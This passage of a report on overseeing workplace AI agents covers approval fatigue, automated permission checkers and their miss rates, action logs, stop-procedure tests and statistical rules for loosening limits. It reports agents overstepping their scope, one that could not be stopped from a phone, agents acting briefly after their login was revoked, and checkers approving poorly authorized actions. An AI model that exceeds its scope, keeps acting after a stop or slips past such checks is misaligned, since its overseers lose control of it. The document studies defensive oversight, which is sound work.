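The company also leaves out the "always allow" button for external messages and deletions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. They also recommend making it clear whether an action is reversible, and letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If Devon rejects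 a refund email because the amount is wrong, the agent should correct the amount, but if he rejects it because only the finance team may promise refunds, the agent should stop drafting refund emails.

Even a good request needs an alert reviewer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents for a long time wears down the attention and expertise needed to supervise them. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue. Their argument draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, and they didn't test whether rotation helps with agents. Rotation takes little effort, though, so the company changes its reviewers every week.

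### What automated review catches

A second model can check an action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

In Anthropic's test, the checker blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six that the checker missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. When commands are as plainly dangerous as these, a tired human reviewer blocks almost nothing that the checker doesn't already block.

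OpenAI's results look similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checker for the coding agent Codex caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. With the checker on, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

An independent test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as deleting old test files without being told whose. In 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the agent broke a rule that nobody had stated. The researchers then added a sentence to each request limiting the agent to a specific environment, owner and part of the software, and had the permission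 checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker and test | Bad actions it approved | Acceptable actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on 52 real actions that went too far and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, on 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex, on invented cases and real requests | 10% | 0.9% |
| Three checkers, on vague requests | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |
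| The same three, after the researchers stated the limits | 8% to 26% | 2% to 3% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

These results are compatible because the tests measured different skills. The checkers are good at recognizing obviously dangerous actions but poor at guessing unstated limits. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Stating the limits also improved the agents, which proposed no excessive actions in 384 new runs.

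This matters even more for unprompted actions because no request sets their limits, so the company writes a scope statement for each channel, such as "The agent may suggest edits to documents in the Releases folder that this team owns, and to no others." The statement guides the agent and gives the checker something to check against. Statements will sometimes be incomplete or outdated, and Yang and colleagues didn't test those cases.

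The checker must also reject actions that lack permission. Even when the limits were stated, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the possible damage looked small or reversible.

A company can test its rules by running the same case through its checker several times. Gomes and McPeak describe doing this for the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. When the checker gave mixed results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, they usually found that the rule was unclear. Their checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they give no figure for the bad actions it misses.

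Anthropic warns that automated review does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Under the company's policy, enforced controls come first, and a checker reviews the actions those controls allow. A person also approves any action that reaches outside the company or deletes something.

### Recording actions and their reasons

For every unprompted action, the log should let a reviewer reconstruct what happened without asking the agent. An entry for the double charge might look like this:

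| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Replied in the payments thread at 10:42 |
| Trigger | The agent's own judgment |
| Message that led to it | Customer complaint, posted at 10:40 |
| Reason the agent gave | The records show two payments for one order |
| Data it read | Two payment records |
| Rule that allowed it | Thread replies, third of five today |
| Approved by | Nobody; approval not required |
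| Version | Model, instructions and tools in use at the time |

The agent's stated reason for acting may not be the real one, so the log also includes the original message and the data the agent read. It records the agent's version because someone may have changed the agent since then or restored an earlier version, which OpenAI allows with workspace agents.

Each week, a reviewer reads 20 unprompted actions and 20 messages the agent read but did not answer. Without the second sample, the reviewer would find no fault with an agent that had stopped responding. The logs contain personal data, so the Munich office needs a deletion date for them.

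### Testing the stop procedure

The company tests its stop procedure every quarter and whenever the vendor changes how stopping works:

1. In a test channel, someone asks the agent to add a numbered line to a document every ten seconds.
2. A colleague without administrator rights tries to stop it from a phone.
3. They count the lines that appear after the stop.
4. An administrator checks whether scheduled jobs, queued messages and any second runs have stopped too.
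5. The team restarts the task, and the administrator revokes the agent's login while it is running. They count the extra lines again.
6. An hour later, someone checks that nothing has resumed by itself.

The test includes stopping the agent from a phone because Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from hers. The company counts the log lines that appear after it revokes the login because the agent may be able to keep using the login briefly, as with Claude Tag. Six more lines mean the agent kept working for about a minute, which is long enough to send many emails. At least one test a year should be run at night, with whoever is on call.

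### When to relax a limit

The Google participants who wanted agents to earn autonomy didn't say how much good work would be enough. Suppose an agent suggests 50 document edits a day and the documents' owners review them all. The company wants to know when the agent may make some edits directly. The company defines a serious error as one that discloses something it shouldn't, misleads a customer or takes more than an hour to repair.

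After 300 edits without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 1%, assuming the edits are independent. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 300 edits is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of edits gives almost the same bound.

At a serious-error rate of 1%, an agent that makes 50 edits a day averages one serious error every two working days, or 125 in a working year of 250 days. The company decides it can accept at most one a month, and that limit determines how many edits the agent may make without review.

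| Edits without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Worst case at 50 edits a day | Unreviewed edits a day that keep the worst case to one serious error a month | Working days needed at 50 edits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | One every two working days | About 5 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About one a month | About 48 | 60 |
| 37,500 | 0.008% | One a year | About 600 | 750 |

The promotion rule follows from the table. After 300 clean edits, the agent may make five edits a day directly, only in that team's documents, while the owners keep reviewing the rest. It needs about 3,000 clean edits before it may make nearly all of its 50 daily edits directly. The agent may never send external messages directly, because one serious error a month would be too many and three years of clean drafts is too long to wait.

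The agent might still pass by luck. One with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of making 300 edits without a serious error. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If the company restarts the count after every serious error, even an agent with a 1% error rate will eventually make 300 clean edits in a row. This takes about 1,900 edits on average, or less than eight weeks at 50 edits a day. The company therefore allows two attempts, then changes the agent's instructions or tools before another attempt.

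The edits also have to be independent. If the agent makes the same correction in ten copies of a document, that is evidence of only one correct edit. If the 300 edits were 30 different ones, each repeated ten times, the upper bound would be closer to 10%. The company counts one edit per document and collects the edits over at least four weeks, so that the sample includes busy and quiet periods.

Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a fraction, the company has to divide the bound by that fraction. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, 300 apparently clean edits would support an upper bound of only about 7%. If they catch 76%, as people did in the fullest format tested by Hossain and colleagues, the bound would be about 1.3%. The company can estimate the share its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the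 queue and counting how many they find.

Some changes void the record altogether, because the calculation applies only to the same agent doing the same kind of work:

- **A new model** may make different mistakes, even if it is better on average. New instructions can have the same effect.
- **New tools** allow errors that couldn't have occurred in the sample. An agent that has edited 3,000 documents safely has shown nothing about how it would use a payment system.
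- **Hostile messages** change what the agent reads. The 300 edits came from ordinary work by colleagues, while an attacker will look for the one message in 10,000 that makes the agent fail, then send it repeatedly.

After any of these changes, the agent goes back to suggesting edits and the count returns to zero. If the company can't find out when the vendor changes the model, it should also put the agent back under full review.

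### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

An agent that waits for approval gives work back to the people it should be helping. Agents are most valuable when nobody is available to approve their actions. If an agent finds the cause of an outage at three in the morning and has to wait until nine for permission to fix it, customers lose six more hours of service. Strict limits also mostly restrict harmless work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface looked irreversible, and argued that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

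Limits can make a company less safe if people evade them. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed its permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that in 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking.

These are good reasons to restrict only a few actions. The policy leaves the agent free to read, search and report what it finds, as Team Agent did with the obscure bug. For the outage, someone at the company can approve in advance both a remedy and the event that triggers it, such as returning to the previous release when two separate monitors detect a failure.

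The 0.8% figure is a weaker argument for removing gates from emails and deletions, because a model made the estimate, about half of the actions were software engineering, and the gates are meant for the irreversible ones. Still, the policy will sometimes make a customer wait until morning for an email that the agent wrote correctly overnight.

### Should an agent ever start work unasked?

A request shows that someone wants the work, sets limits on it, and leaves a person waiting to check the result. Without one, the company has to rely on scope statements, gates, logs and reviewers. These are weak replacements, since automated checkers often miss unstated limits and people grant many approvals they should refuse. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the reviewers will also get worse with practice. Coworkers who never chose the agent have to put up with its interruptions. A company could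 avoid most of these problems by having the agent act only when someone asks, and anyone who wanted its help could still get it.

But people can't ask about a fault they don't suspect. A request doesn't make an agent safe either, since Yue and the engineer at Meta both made requests and their agents did more than they asked. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid an alert when an automated test fails, even though a person chose both the test and the alert.

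The objection to unprompted action is much stronger for changes than for information. A useless reply in a thread wastes a minute, but an email to the wrong customer may be impossible to take back. The policy therefore never lets the agent send something outside the company, change permissions or delete anything on its own judgment.

If nobody has time to read the weekly sample or run the stop test, the company can't reliably tell when its other limits have failed, so it should set the agent to respond only when mentioned.
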